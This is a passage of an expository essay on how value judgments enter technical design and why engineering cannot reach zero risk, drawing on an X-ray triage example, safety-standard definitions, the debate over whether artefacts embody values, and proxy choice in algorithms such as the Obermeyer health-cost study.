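# Value judgments in technical design and why engineering cannot reach zero risk

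## The two claims and the terms they need

Technical design means deciding what a product, program or process will be like before people use it. Designers must decide what it is for, which measurements to rely on, what counts as a failure and how much effort to spend on preventing each kind. Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether such reasoning can avoid judgments about what is good or important. Statisticians and safety engineers have studied the related question of how much error and danger careful work can remove. Research on risk has grown into a major interdisciplinary field since the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007).

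The first claim is that technical choices contain value judgments. At some points in a design, the facts do not settle what to do, and somebody has to make a *value-laden* choice by deciding what matters more. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson describes a strategy for keeping values out of machine learning, which builds programs whose rules come from examples. The strategy is based on the assumption that values affect only the data that go in and the decisions that come out. Johnson objects that the design itself also involves value-laden choices, and the first claim covers these too. Calling a choice value-laden describes how people have to make it and leaves open whether the resulting technology is good or bad.

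The other claim is that no design removes all error or all risk. Most safety practitioners accept this, but not all. *On Acceptable Risk*, an EHS Today article by the safety consultants Manuele and Main, describes a training course whose participants held that zero risk is the legitimate goal in a workplace. Their instructor could not persuade them otherwise. Manuele and Main side with William Lowrance, who wrote in 1976 that nothing is absolutely free of risk and that safety therefore comes in degrees. The claim applies to a whole system operating among people. A designer can still sometimes remove one particular danger completely, for instance by replacing a flammable material with one that does not burn, and a program can be right every time on an easy enough task.

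The two claims are connected wherever a system can go wrong in more than one way. If some errors must remain, someone chooses which ones, and therefore who is harmed by them. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates it with the approval of a drug. If researchers wrongly judge the drug safe, some people die of its side effects, and if they wrongly judge it unsafe, others die of the disease it would have treated. The choice can also be implicit, as when a person leaves a factory setting unchanged and so accepts the errors that come with it.

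### A queue of chest X-rays

An emergency department might use a computer program to check the chest X-rays of patients with a cough and a fever while they wait for a doctor. The program looks for signs of pneumonia and moves the patients it flags to the front of the queue. A doctor eventually sees every patient, so the program affects only how long each one waits.

Hospitals already use software of this general kind. According to *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, chest radiography is the most common radiological examination in the world, and a shortage of radiologists often leaves a backlog of unread images. Triage software sorts the backlog by urgency. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull from 512 minutes to 19. But reordering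 a queue does not always help. In the randomized trial *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, researchers switched prioritization on or off from day to day and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care. The median time to a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray scan, was 53 days whether prioritization was on or off. The pneumonia example assumes an emergency department because a delay of hours can matter there.

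To build the program, developers first collect a *dataset* of X-rays from past patients, each with a *label* of 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. Somebody assigned each label, perhaps a radiologist who looked at the image, and it can be wrong. The *model* is a formula that takes the brightness of every point in an image and returns a number. The formula contains many adjustable quantities, called *parameters*, and if these are arbitrary, the number is meaningless. The *learning algorithm* sets the parameters. It computes the model's outputs for labelled images, compares them with the labels, changes the parameters slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this many times.

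"Closer" needs a measure, and the *objective function* supplies it. This is the formula whose value the learning algorithm raises or lowers; when it measures error, its usual name is *loss function*. A simple one is the average squared difference between output and label:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of images, xᵢ is one image, yᵢ is its label, θ stands for all the parameters, and f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output, a number between 0 and 1. If an image has the label 1, an output of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and an output of 0.2 adds 0.64, so correcting the second output reduces the sum far more. Developers can choose a different formula, which will usually lead the learning algorithm to different parameters.

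The model's output for a new patient is the *score*. A higher score means that the image has more in common with the images labeled as pneumonia. Developers have to check separately whether a score of 0.7 also means a 70% chance of pneumonia.

Before scores can change anyone's place in a queue, the hospital also needs a *decision threshold*, the score above which the program flags a patient. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a real example from hChestXR, a commercial chest X-ray program in routine hospital use. The program gives each image eight scores from 1 to 100, one for each type of finding, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs, and reports a finding when its score is above 50. The manufacturer had set that threshold and the hospital kept it. The researchers had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they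 could not work out how the program would have performed with a different threshold.

Once there is a threshold, every patient falls into one of four groups.

| | Program flags the patient | Program does not flag the patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient has pneumonia** | True positive: a sick person moves ahead | False negative: a sick person waits |
| **Patient does not have pneumonia** | False positive: a person without pneumonia moves ahead | True negative: a person without pneumonia waits |

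Statisticians also call the false positive a type I error and the false negative a type II error. A "positive" result is one that indicates the thing the test was built to find, so the names swap if the target changes. In a program built to pick out healthy lungs, a missed pneumonia would be a false positive. The same terms apply outside medicine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanics are unsure whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect. Delaying the flight when the engine is sound is a false positive, and flying with a defective engine is a false negative.

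The two errors in the X-ray queue also harm different people. A false negative harms the patient the program missed, while a false positive mainly harms the patients who wait longer because someone else was wrongly flagged, and some of them may have pneumonia.

### Facts, values and two kinds of standard

A *descriptive* statement is about how things are: "the program misses pneumonia more often in patients over eighty than in younger adults." A *normative* statement is about how things ought to be, or what is good: "the program should not serve old people worse than young ones." The hospital can check the descriptive statement against its records, but two people who both accept it may still disagree about the normative one.

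A *value* is something that gives people a reason to favour one state of affairs over another, such as health, fairness, privacy or low cost. Values are not just whatever people want, since people can want things that are not worth having and neglect things that are. A *value judgment* applies values to a particular case and ranks them when they conflict.

Some expressions describe and evaluate at once, and philosophers call the concepts behind them *thick*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on objectivity gives the example "dangerous technology". Someone who uses the phrase is making a factual claim about what the technology might do and also judging it. Calling a patient in the queue "urgent" works in much the same way.

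Only some values are moral. *Epistemic* values are standards aimed at truth or knowledge, such as predictive accuracy, consistency, simplicity and explanatory power. These can conflict. For example, a researcher fitting a curve to measurements can often choose between a complicated curve that passes close to every point and a simple one that misses some of them by a little, and has to judge how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. This is a value judgment, but philosophers of science tend to regard it as harmless because both standards are supposed to lead towards the truth. *Non-epistemic* values, also called contextual values, are moral, personal, social, political and cultural values, such as justice, pleasure and care for the natural environment. Wanting a pneumonia score to be accurate reflects an epistemic value, while wanting the sickest patient to see a doctor first reflects a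 non-epistemic one.

Hardly anyone would dispute that designers trade accuracy against simplicity, both of which are usually counted as epistemic values. The contested claim is that non-epistemic values also enter technical choices. The line between the two kinds is also disputed. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that standards such as simplicity and consistency are not purely epistemic and can carry social and political values into scientific judgment.

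### Harm, risk and two meanings of safety

*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a common reference for safety terms. Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. In the emergency department, the harm might be a pneumonia that worsens in the waiting room, and the hazard is a ranking that can put a sick person at the back of the queue.

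*Risk*, in the same vocabulary, is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the X-ray queue, it depends on how many people with pneumonia pass through, how often the program misses one of them, and whether a nurse notices that someone in the waiting room is struggling to breathe. Error and risk are therefore different quantities. If the nurse catches a missed case in time, the program has made an error but no harm occurs. A hospital can also lower the risk by hiring more nurses, even if the program makes just as many mistakes.

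Guide 51 does not specify a formula for "combination". Professional risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of an event by a measure of its severity, often the number of deaths, to get the *expectation value*. An accident with a one in a thousand chance of killing ten people then has a risk of 0.01 deaths. So does an accident with a one in a hundred thousand chance of killing a thousand people, and the number alone does not distinguish them. Other practitioners use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each pairing of a verbal grade of probability, from "improbable" to "frequent", with a grade of severity. In ordinary speech, people use "risk" more loosely still, both for a possible harm, as when they call lung cancer a risk of smoking, and for its cause, as when they call smoking a health risk.

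*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after designers have taken measures to reduce it. If the hospital sets a maximum waiting time and has a nurse check on everyone who is waiting, a patient may still deteriorate between checks, and that possibility is part of the residual risk. ISO/IEC defines *tolerable risk* as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and the Guide treats "acceptable risk" as a synonym. *Safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. By this definition, a safe product can still injure someone, and an unchanged product can become unsafe if society comes to accept less risk.

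Many people mean something stronger by "safe." In *Safety Engineering*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes *absolute safety*, the certainty that no accident or other harm will occur, from *relative safety*, which means that harm is unlikely but possible. Everyday speech often uses the absolute sense, while engineering standards set various levels of relative safety. Hansson regards this ambiguity as a common cause of misunderstanding between experts and the public. A hospital manager who calls the X-ray program safe may mean that harmful delays are rare enough to accept, while a patient may take this to mean that there will be none. The 1999 edition of Guide 51 ruled out the absolute sense, stating that "there can be no absolute safety." The current edition states that all products and systems carry some residual risk, and it discourages the label "safe" where it adds no information.

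### Known and unknown probabilities

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is not certain, gives "risk" another meaning. A decision is *under risk* if the person deciding knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It is *under uncertainty* if the probabilities are unknown or known too imprecisely, as when a forecaster can only put the chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.4. Some theorists keep a further term, *decision under ignorance*, for cases with no information about probabilities.

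In everyday usage, by contrast, uncertainty depends on what a person knows, while risk depends largely on facts about the world. A walker who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain about being poisoned by one, but is at no risk of it, because grass snakes have no poison.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that the only clear-cut decisions under risk are textbook cases, with dice or coins that everyone takes to be fair. Almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and treating one as a decision under risk is a simplification, though often a reasonable one. Engineers with long, well-documented experience of a component can treat its failure rate as known, but for a new type of component they have only an expert's estimate, which they should expect to revise. An exact figure from an expert does not turn uncertainty into risk for everyone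 else, because experts have been wrong before and Hansson considers it rational to allow for that. Doubt that comes from lack of knowledge, which can include doubt about the probabilities themselves, is called *epistemic uncertainty*.

A hospital that has used the X-ray program for years, and has followed up the patients the program did not flag, can estimate fairly reliably how often it misses pneumonia. A hospital that installed the program last week has only the developers' estimate, which comes from other patients and other X-ray machines. Its managers can plan as if that miss rate were known, but they do not yet know whether it applies to their own patients and machines.

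## Whether an artefact can embody a value, and why that is not a verdict on it

A designer can make a choice based on values without the product itself containing any. Defenders of the *value-neutrality thesis* hold that artefacts never contain values, and that only what people do with them can be good or bad. On their view, a bridge is only steel and concrete, even if its engineers argued over cost and safety. Similarly, a knife is neither good nor bad in itself, whether someone uses it to peel an orange for a starving man or to commit murder.

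Miller notes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that academic philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis that technology is value-neutral, while the general public and many developers take it for granted. Philosophers debate a strong version of the thesis, that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values. Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality* that critics can therefore grant that many artefacts are neutral, because one clear counterexample would refute the thesis.

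### Pitt's challenge

The fullest defence comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who published it in 2014. Miller reconstructs it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

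Pitt accepts that artefacts embody values in a trivial sense. Every human decision involves values, including an engineer's decision that a cheaper way of casting a ceiling is safe enough. If "this ceiling embodies values" means only that people with values decided how to make it, the same is true of everything people make, so the statement is uninformative.

For the second premise, Pitt asks his reader to look at the drawing of a road bridge and point to the value. The drawing has one number for the height of the bridge and another for the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled reason to call one a value and the other a measurement. He makes the same point about the finished road, which consists of stone and pavement, by asking what colour its values are and how much they weigh.

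Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would embody. The president of his university may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and someone else may think it has no place at a university. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) calls this the "too many values" argument. It supports the version of neutrality that Pitt says he has defended most seriously, which is that even if artefacts could embody values, so many would be involved that the claim would mean nothing significant.

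Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. An endorsement is a state of mind, and artefacts have no minds, so by definition no artefact can embody a value. Miller objects to this, as do Costa and Andrade, who add that Pitt himself had warned against winning arguments by definition. Heyndels argues that Pitt confuses the things people endorse, such as fairness and loyalty, with the act of endorsing them. If a value is instead something that gives people a reason to favour one state of affairs over another, whether an artefact can embody one remains an open question.

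Miller also attacks the first premise, arguing that a value can be present even if nobody can detect it. A blind admirer of archery may be unable to recognise an excellent archer, but the archer is still excellent. City benches with bars between the seats keep homeless people from lying down, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice what the bars are for. Heyndels is not persuaded, and he seems to be right, because Pitt requires only that somebody could identify the value. A person who cannot program will not discover from a social network's code that it boosts the owner's posts, but a programmer can. Similarly, most passers-by miss the purpose of the bars, but Miller has identified it. His objection therefore does not refute the first premise, though Pitt never argues for it, and whether Pitt's argument succeeds depends mainly on the second.

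### What a sea dike is for

Pitt finds no values in the blueprint because he admits only the kind of fact a physicist would record. Heyndels objects that nobody can describe an artefact adequately in those terms. Mass and shape do not distinguish a working car from a broken one, since "broken" means that the car does not do what it is for. Artefacts also have functions, and researchers routinely identify functions. Biologists do it for the heart, and historians do it for buildings, by comparing sources and testing rival explanations. The number on Pitt's drawing gives only a height, but there can be evidence about why the engineer chose it.

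Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, base their case on function. They first separate the distinction between final and instrumental value from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value, which people often merge. Something has *final* value if it is valued for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valued as a means. *Extrinsic* value depends on a relation to something else, as the value of a mother's wedding ring depends on whose ring it was, while intrinsic value does not. They concede that no artefact has intrinsic value, because an object is an artefact only through its relation to human intentions. If the neutrality thesis claims only this, it is almost impossible to deny and not very interesting. The version worth disputing is that artefacts cannot have moral value that is both final and extrinsic.

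Kroes and van de Poel's counterexample is the sea dike. A kitchen knife's function is to cut, and any good that comes of the cutting, such as a healthy meal, is separate from that function. But a sea dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which is hardly distinguishable from safety against flooding, and people value safety for its own sake. On this account, an artefact embodies a value if it meets two conditions: its designers made it for that value, and the properties they gave it can achieve or contribute to the value in suitable circumstances. A natural ridge of rock that keeps out the sea fails the first condition because nobody designed it, and a dike that washes away in the first high tide fails the second, however good its designers' intentions. Kroes and van de Poel therefore distinguish between the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies and the value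 people realise when they use it.

Considering an artefact's function also answers most of the "too many values" argument. A contractor may have joined the dike project for the profit and a young engineer for the experience. Costa and Andrade point out that such motives explain why people took part but do not characterise what they built. Not every use reveals a function, either. A chair thrown at an enemy is still a thing to sit on. The football stadium remains a hard case, because a university may have built it for several purposes. But the critics need only one clear example, and the dike is one, so they can leave the stadium unresolved.

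### The Long Island bridges

The best-known example is less secure. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York, built too low for buses to pass under. According to Winner, Moses did this to keep Black people, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Winner drew on a biography by Robert Caro for his account of Moses's motives. In 1999 Bernward Joerges challenged that evidence, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper disputed the story.

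Philosophers still use the example, but with a caveat. Miller treats the story as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels remarks that a merely possible case would be enough to refute a thesis about what artefacts cannot do. He also regards the dispute itself as a point against Pitt, because historians could not argue over evidence about what an artefact was for if its purpose were unidentifiable in principle. That is fair, but it doesn't support the charge against Moses.

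Miller offers a test for cases like this. An artefact may be said to embody a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A warning sign passes easily because its shape and reflective surface help drivers see the danger in time and would make little sense otherwise. The bench with bars passes if the bars do nothing except keep people from lying down. If they also help elderly people get up, they have another justification, and the test no longer shows that the bench embodies hostility to homeless people.

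The bridges would likewise fail Miller's test for racism if building them low were a sensible way to save money, even if Moses was a racist and welcomed the result. Miller presents the test as a sufficient condition, so failing it does not prove that a value is absent. The test also relies on a judgment about which justifications are *reasonable*, and people with different values may disagree about that. Still, it gives Pitt the principled distinction he asked for between the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed. The roadbed has to be a certain depth to carry traffic, but the height may not have a similar justification.

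Miller also answers the charge of triviality, arguing that values in artefacts differ from values in other decisions because objects last. Racial attitudes in the United States changed a great deal after Moses's time, but the bridges remained. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, whereas doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water mains and power lines. Laws and customs can also be hard to change, so the difference is one of degree. But it is large enough that calling a value "built in" means more than that people once made a decision.

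### Artefacts that change what people do

Other critics of neutrality start from the user. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher who studies how technologies mediate between people and the world, disputes the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". In his view, a gun changes the situation by making its holder a potential gunman and the opponent a potential victim. When a shooting follows, he attributes the agency to the person and the gun together, though he does not deny human responsibility. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, borrows Verbeek's more ordinary example of the microwave oven, which made a quick frozen meal for one possible and so made eating alone more attractive.

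Miller doubts that an argument from experience can show that artefacts embody values. During about three years of non-combat military service, he carried an M-16 rifle that felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it had been like becoming a superhero and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger. If the value of a gun lies in how it feels to hold one, Miller's gun and Canada's had different values. Pitt rejects talk of agency in things altogether, and remarks in *Ethical Colonialism* (2004) that having to walk around a tree is no reason to call the tree an agent.

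David Morrow's argument doesn't depend on technologies having agency or inner experience. According to an essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he argues that technologies are not always neutral because they change how much money or effort some options take. This can make some collective action problems more likely, where each person does what suits them and the group ends up worse off. If a new sonar device made it easy to find the last shoals in a bay, every crew would have a reason to buy one, and together they might destroy the fishery although none of them wanted to. Looking only for bad intentions among the users would miss the device's contribution.

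A defender of neutrality can accept nearly all of this. Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn hold a weaker thesis, described by Tollon, which grants that an artefact can affect the moral evaluation of an action. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, which kills ten million people if there is a small atomic bomb inside and hurts nobody if the suitcase is empty. The bomb matters because of its consequences, but so does a landslide, which doesn't embody anything. Verbeek and Morrow show that an account of wrongdoing is often poor if it leaves out the tools. Showing that the tools contain values requires something more, such as a designer's purpose or a reason to count the options themselves as valuable.

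Michael Klenk takes the second course. Tollon reports that he starts from dissatisfaction with the sea-dike account. If the designers' intentions fix an artefact's value, that value can disappear when the artefact stops working, but it can never turn into a different one, because nobody can change what the designers intended. Intentions are also hard to establish. Two engineers might make physically identical devices for different purposes, and the account does not settle whose purpose counts. And if the value comes from the designers' intentions, it is unclear why anyone should say it is in the artefact.

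Klenk proposes looking at *affordances* instead. The term comes from the psychology of perception and means the actions an object makes possible for a given kind of creature. A desk affords writing to an adult human and shelter to a small animal. On this account, an artefact embodies a value if it enables valuable actions. Affordances depend on the user but are objective, since a glass of water affords drinking even to someone who is not thirsty.

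Tollon thinks the account needs to explain why people take up some possibilities and ignore others, and adds two concepts to it. The first is *meaningfulness*. The same forest path is a way out for a stranger and the way home for someone who lives at the end of it. The second is *force*, how strongly an artefact invites an action. A handgun and an AK-47 both afford killing, but Tollon argues that the AK-47 invites it more strongly. Design choices can alter force without adding or removing options. When British employers began to enrol workers in pension schemes by default and let them opt out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points, according to a study Tollon cites.

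The affordance account allows for change and does not require anyone to guess at intentions, but an object affords many things. A kitchen knife affords stabbing as well as slicing. If each affordance carried a value, the knife would embody both values, and Pitt's complaint about too many values would apply again. Weighting affordances by their force helps, because some then count for more than others. But force depends partly on users' psychology, so determining it requires observing users as well as inspecting the object.

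Heyndels still bases the value an artefact embodies on intentions, but he includes those of later users. According to most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people. Others used it for that, and Heyndels suggests that such uses help explain why dynamite continued to exist. He argues that an artefact's embodied value can change if most users put it to a purpose that differs morally from the designer's. This answers Klenk's objection about change and preserves the difference between the knife and the dike.

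Costa and Andrade are the most willing to make concessions. They write that Pitt may even be correct that artefacts do not embody values, but that he is wrong to think morality can apply to an artefact only through values. People can judge what an artefact is for, how it achieves this and what happens as a result, and those judgments can be true or false even if nobody can point to a value in the object. This is probably the strongest part of their case, because it holds even if Pitt is right about the word "embody". They are less convincing when they ask designers to release only products that people cannot use for another purpose. Their own example of the mobile phone contradicts this, since they admit that no designer can stop bank robbers from telephoning one another.

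### Four statements that people run together

Disputes about whether a technology is neutral are often about some other claim. These disputes involve at least four claims, and different evidence settles each.

| Statement | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The design embodies a value | What people made the artefact for, and whether its features can serve that purpose |
| The artefact has good or bad effects | What happens when people use it, compared with what would have happened otherwise |
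| The designer deserves blame | What the designer intended, knew or should have found out, and could have changed |
| A given use is wrong | What the user did, knew and intended |

The wording of the first row follows the function-based accounts. On Klenk's account, the evidence would be about the actions the artefact enables, which is still different from evidence about a designer's guilt.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. A sea dike that competent builders finished last month embodies safety, but no storm has come, so it has not yet protected anyone, and nobody has misused it or deserves blame. A careful cook who cuts a finger on an ordinary kitchen knife has suffered a bad effect of the knife, but the knife does not embody injury, and neither its designer nor the cook did anything wrong. An engineer who skips the stability test on a tall bookcase deserves blame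 even if the bookcase is stable and nobody misuses it. The terrorist with the empty suitcase does wrong if he believes it contains a bomb, although the suitcase harms no one and its maker is innocent.

Real cases usually combine several of the statements, and separating them shows what a dispute is about. If Joerges is right about the evidence on Long Island, there is less reason to say that the bridges embody racism or to blame Moses for a racist design. But passengers whose bus cannot fit under a bridge still cannot take it to the beach. Pitt imagines the opposite case, in which manufacturers respond to the low bridges by selling lower buses and Black passengers reach the beach after all. That would not excuse Moses if he had meant to keep them out.

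People can agree about an artefact's effects and still disagree about whether it embodies a value. In 2009 two users posted a video in which an HP face-tracking camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The engineers need not have wanted this. On Kroes and van de Poel's account, the camera does not embody racism, because no one designed it for that purpose. Miller thinks such failures may reveal the makers' tacit judgments about which users' needs matter, and that those judgments are in the product. For Heyndels, it is enough that an artefact contributes to social inequality and so goes against fairness.

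Pitt traced similar failures in face recognition to the programmers and the data they used. Costa and Andrade answer that programmers with no bias of their own can still produce a program that works worse for some groups. (Whether a learning program's way of drawing conclusions could itself be free of values is a separate dispute.) None of this settles whether the makers are to blame. Heyndels observes that ignorance can be culpable, particularly when somebody makes a new technology for many people. Blame here depends on whether the makers should have tested the product on a wider range of faces, and a person can answer that without deciding where values reside.

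### From "value-laden" to "good" or "bad"

Philosophers call an artefact value-laden, as well as a choice, when it embodies a value. In this debate they use "value" broadly enough to include aims that nobody ought to have, which is why Miller can write of racist values. To get from "this artefact is value-laden" to "this artefact is good", a person has to add further premises:

- The value is one that people have good reason to promote.
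- The artefact actually promotes it in use.
- What it does for that value outweighs what it costs in others. A phone that nobody can break into protects its owner's privacy and also protects criminals from the police.
- No available alternative would be clearly better.

An argument that an artefact is bad needs premises of the same kind, either that people ought to reject its aim or that the loss outweighs the gain. Miller argues that nobody should judge slavery by weighing its economic benefits against its harms, and that the same goes for death camps. But the claim that an aim is too evil to be weighed against anything is itself a moral premise, not part of the artefact's description.

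There is also an older objection to moral verdicts on objects. Kroes and Verbeek explain in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* that, according to traditional ethical theories, only agents and their acts are open to moral judgment. On that view, calling a speed bump good or a gun bad is a category mistake. Calling the gun morally neutral is the same mistake, so the objection doesn't support the claim that artefacts are neutral. Someone who accepts the objection can still say that the council was right to install the speed bump, and for most practical purposes that is the judgment people need.

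Two inferences leave these premises out. One goes from "the artefact is neutral" to "its makers are blameless". Albert Speer, the architect who became Nazi Germany's armaments minister, relied on something like it at the Nuremberg trials. He denied responsibility for the extermination of the Jews and presented himself as a man concerned with the technical side of buildings, not with politics. He later admitted exploiting "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". Miller reports from the work of the philosopher Eric Katz that the designers of the death camps' furnaces gave them extra chambers to burn bodies faster and no means of keeping one person's ashes apart from another's. The designers could hardly have failed to know what the furnaces were for, so they are to blame even if the neutrality thesis is true and the furnaces were only brick and metal. A shopkeeper who sells a knife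 to a customer who has just announced a murder is to blame in the same way, even if the knife is neutral.

Miller also argues that if artefacts were neutral, the case against building a death camp would be weaker, because engineers would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones. Neutrality doesn't seem to imply this. Someone who thinks values lie only in uses can still think every likely use of a particular object is monstrous, and refuse to build it for that reason.

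Pitt worries about the opposite, that people will deny neutrality to blame their machines. Costa and Andrade reply that no court would accept "the machine gun made me do it", and that people who criticise the easy sale of guns are not excusing the killers. A maker and a user can both be responsible for the same death, so blaming the maker need not reduce the user's blame.

It is also a mistake to infer that an artefact is biased or wrong because it is value-laden. Sea dikes and warning signs are value-laden, and hardly anyone would call them biased. The kind of bias people object to is an unjustified, systematic disadvantage for some group, and showing it requires comparing groups. When colour film first appeared, its pigments captured light skin well and dark skin poorly, and developers calibrated their colours with a photograph of a white woman. The complaint against the film is that it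 worked less well for people with dark skin. The program in the X-ray queue embodies a preference for seeing patients with signs of pneumonia sooner. To find out whether it is biased, the hospital would have to compare how often it misses the disease in old and young patients, or in men and women, and then ask whether anything justifies the difference.

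## How values enter through the problem and the data

Developers of a program like the one in the X-ray queue make many decisions before training starts. *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden because building them requires human decisions involving trade-offs that reflect values. Biddle's main case is software that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider such a score at sentencing, although the vendor kept its formula secret. Before training such software, its developers have to decide what the score is for, which event it predicts, whose records to use, who labels them and which to throw away.

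### What the score is for

A court worried about crime by people awaiting trial could commission a score that predicts who will be arrested again. It could also use much the same records to study what makes another arrest less likely, such as housing or drug treatment. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) argues that the central ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, more than its bias or accuracy. If courts only predict individual crime, they may keep detaining people whose time in jail makes them more likely to offend later. The paper recommends using the statistics to look for the causes of crime.

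Researchers can measure whether detention increases later offending, and what a treatment programme costs and achieves. But a court that knew these facts would still have to decide how much liberty a defendant should lose to make other people slightly safer.

### What to predict

No database records whether someone has committed another crime, so developers need a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing they care about. They could use rearrest, reconviction or return to prison, for any offence or only for violent ones, within one year or several. Rearrest includes innocent people whom the police arrested by mistake. Reconviction leaves most of them out, but it also leaves out guilty people whose cases collapsed. Researchers can try to estimate how common each mistake is, but deciding which is worse depends on values.

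Samir Passi and Solon Barocas call the step from a vague goal to a computable one *problem formulation*. An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants might train it to predict sales figures, which are easy to measure but cover only part of the job. Managers' ratings could also cover teamwork, but managers are inconsistent and some are prejudiced. The employer has to choose between a reliable measure of part of the goal and an unreliable measure of more of it.

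The proxy also affects which inputs are worth including. Developers often add every available input because more information usually improves prediction. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that this can backfire when the target is a proxy. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a person's address helps predict arrest even where it has little to do with who commits crimes. Removing the address would then make the program worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. A developer who checks accuracy only against arrest records would keep the address.

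### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

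A health system wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most from its programme. Finding them is a question of cause and effect, since it requires comparing how each patient would do with and without it. Health systems simplified the question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The algorithm's developers then used the cost of a patient's future health care to represent need.

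The researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's scores and to patients' insurance claims and medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. If their scores were above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

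If R is a patient's score and H a measure of the patient's health in the year the score is meant to predict, the algorithm treats the two groups alike in the relevant sense when

E[H | R, White] = E[H | R, Black]

E stands for the average, so the equation means that Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill on average. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). The algorithm still predicted costs, its target, about equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested only those predictions would have found little wrong.

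The averages for the whole sample show how this could happen. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* points out that even equal spending did not mean equal need, because more of the money for Black patients went to care such as emergency treatment for diabetes complications.

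To estimate the bias's effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

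Cost was a poor target here because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, though it would be a reasonable target for an insurer setting its budget. The number of chronic conditions fits that purpose better, but it is also a proxy. A plain count gives well-controlled high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, so someone has to decide whether the count is good enough.

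Later researchers have tried to detect this kind of problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets before developers build the full system. With a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, it could identify the least biased target among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. Someone still has to propose the candidate targets. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) places the responsibility on the executives who buy the software, at a time when the US government is narrowing its own requirements. Runquist offers them an equity checklist to use before a purchase and contract clauses that require vendors to disclose more.

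### Whose records to use

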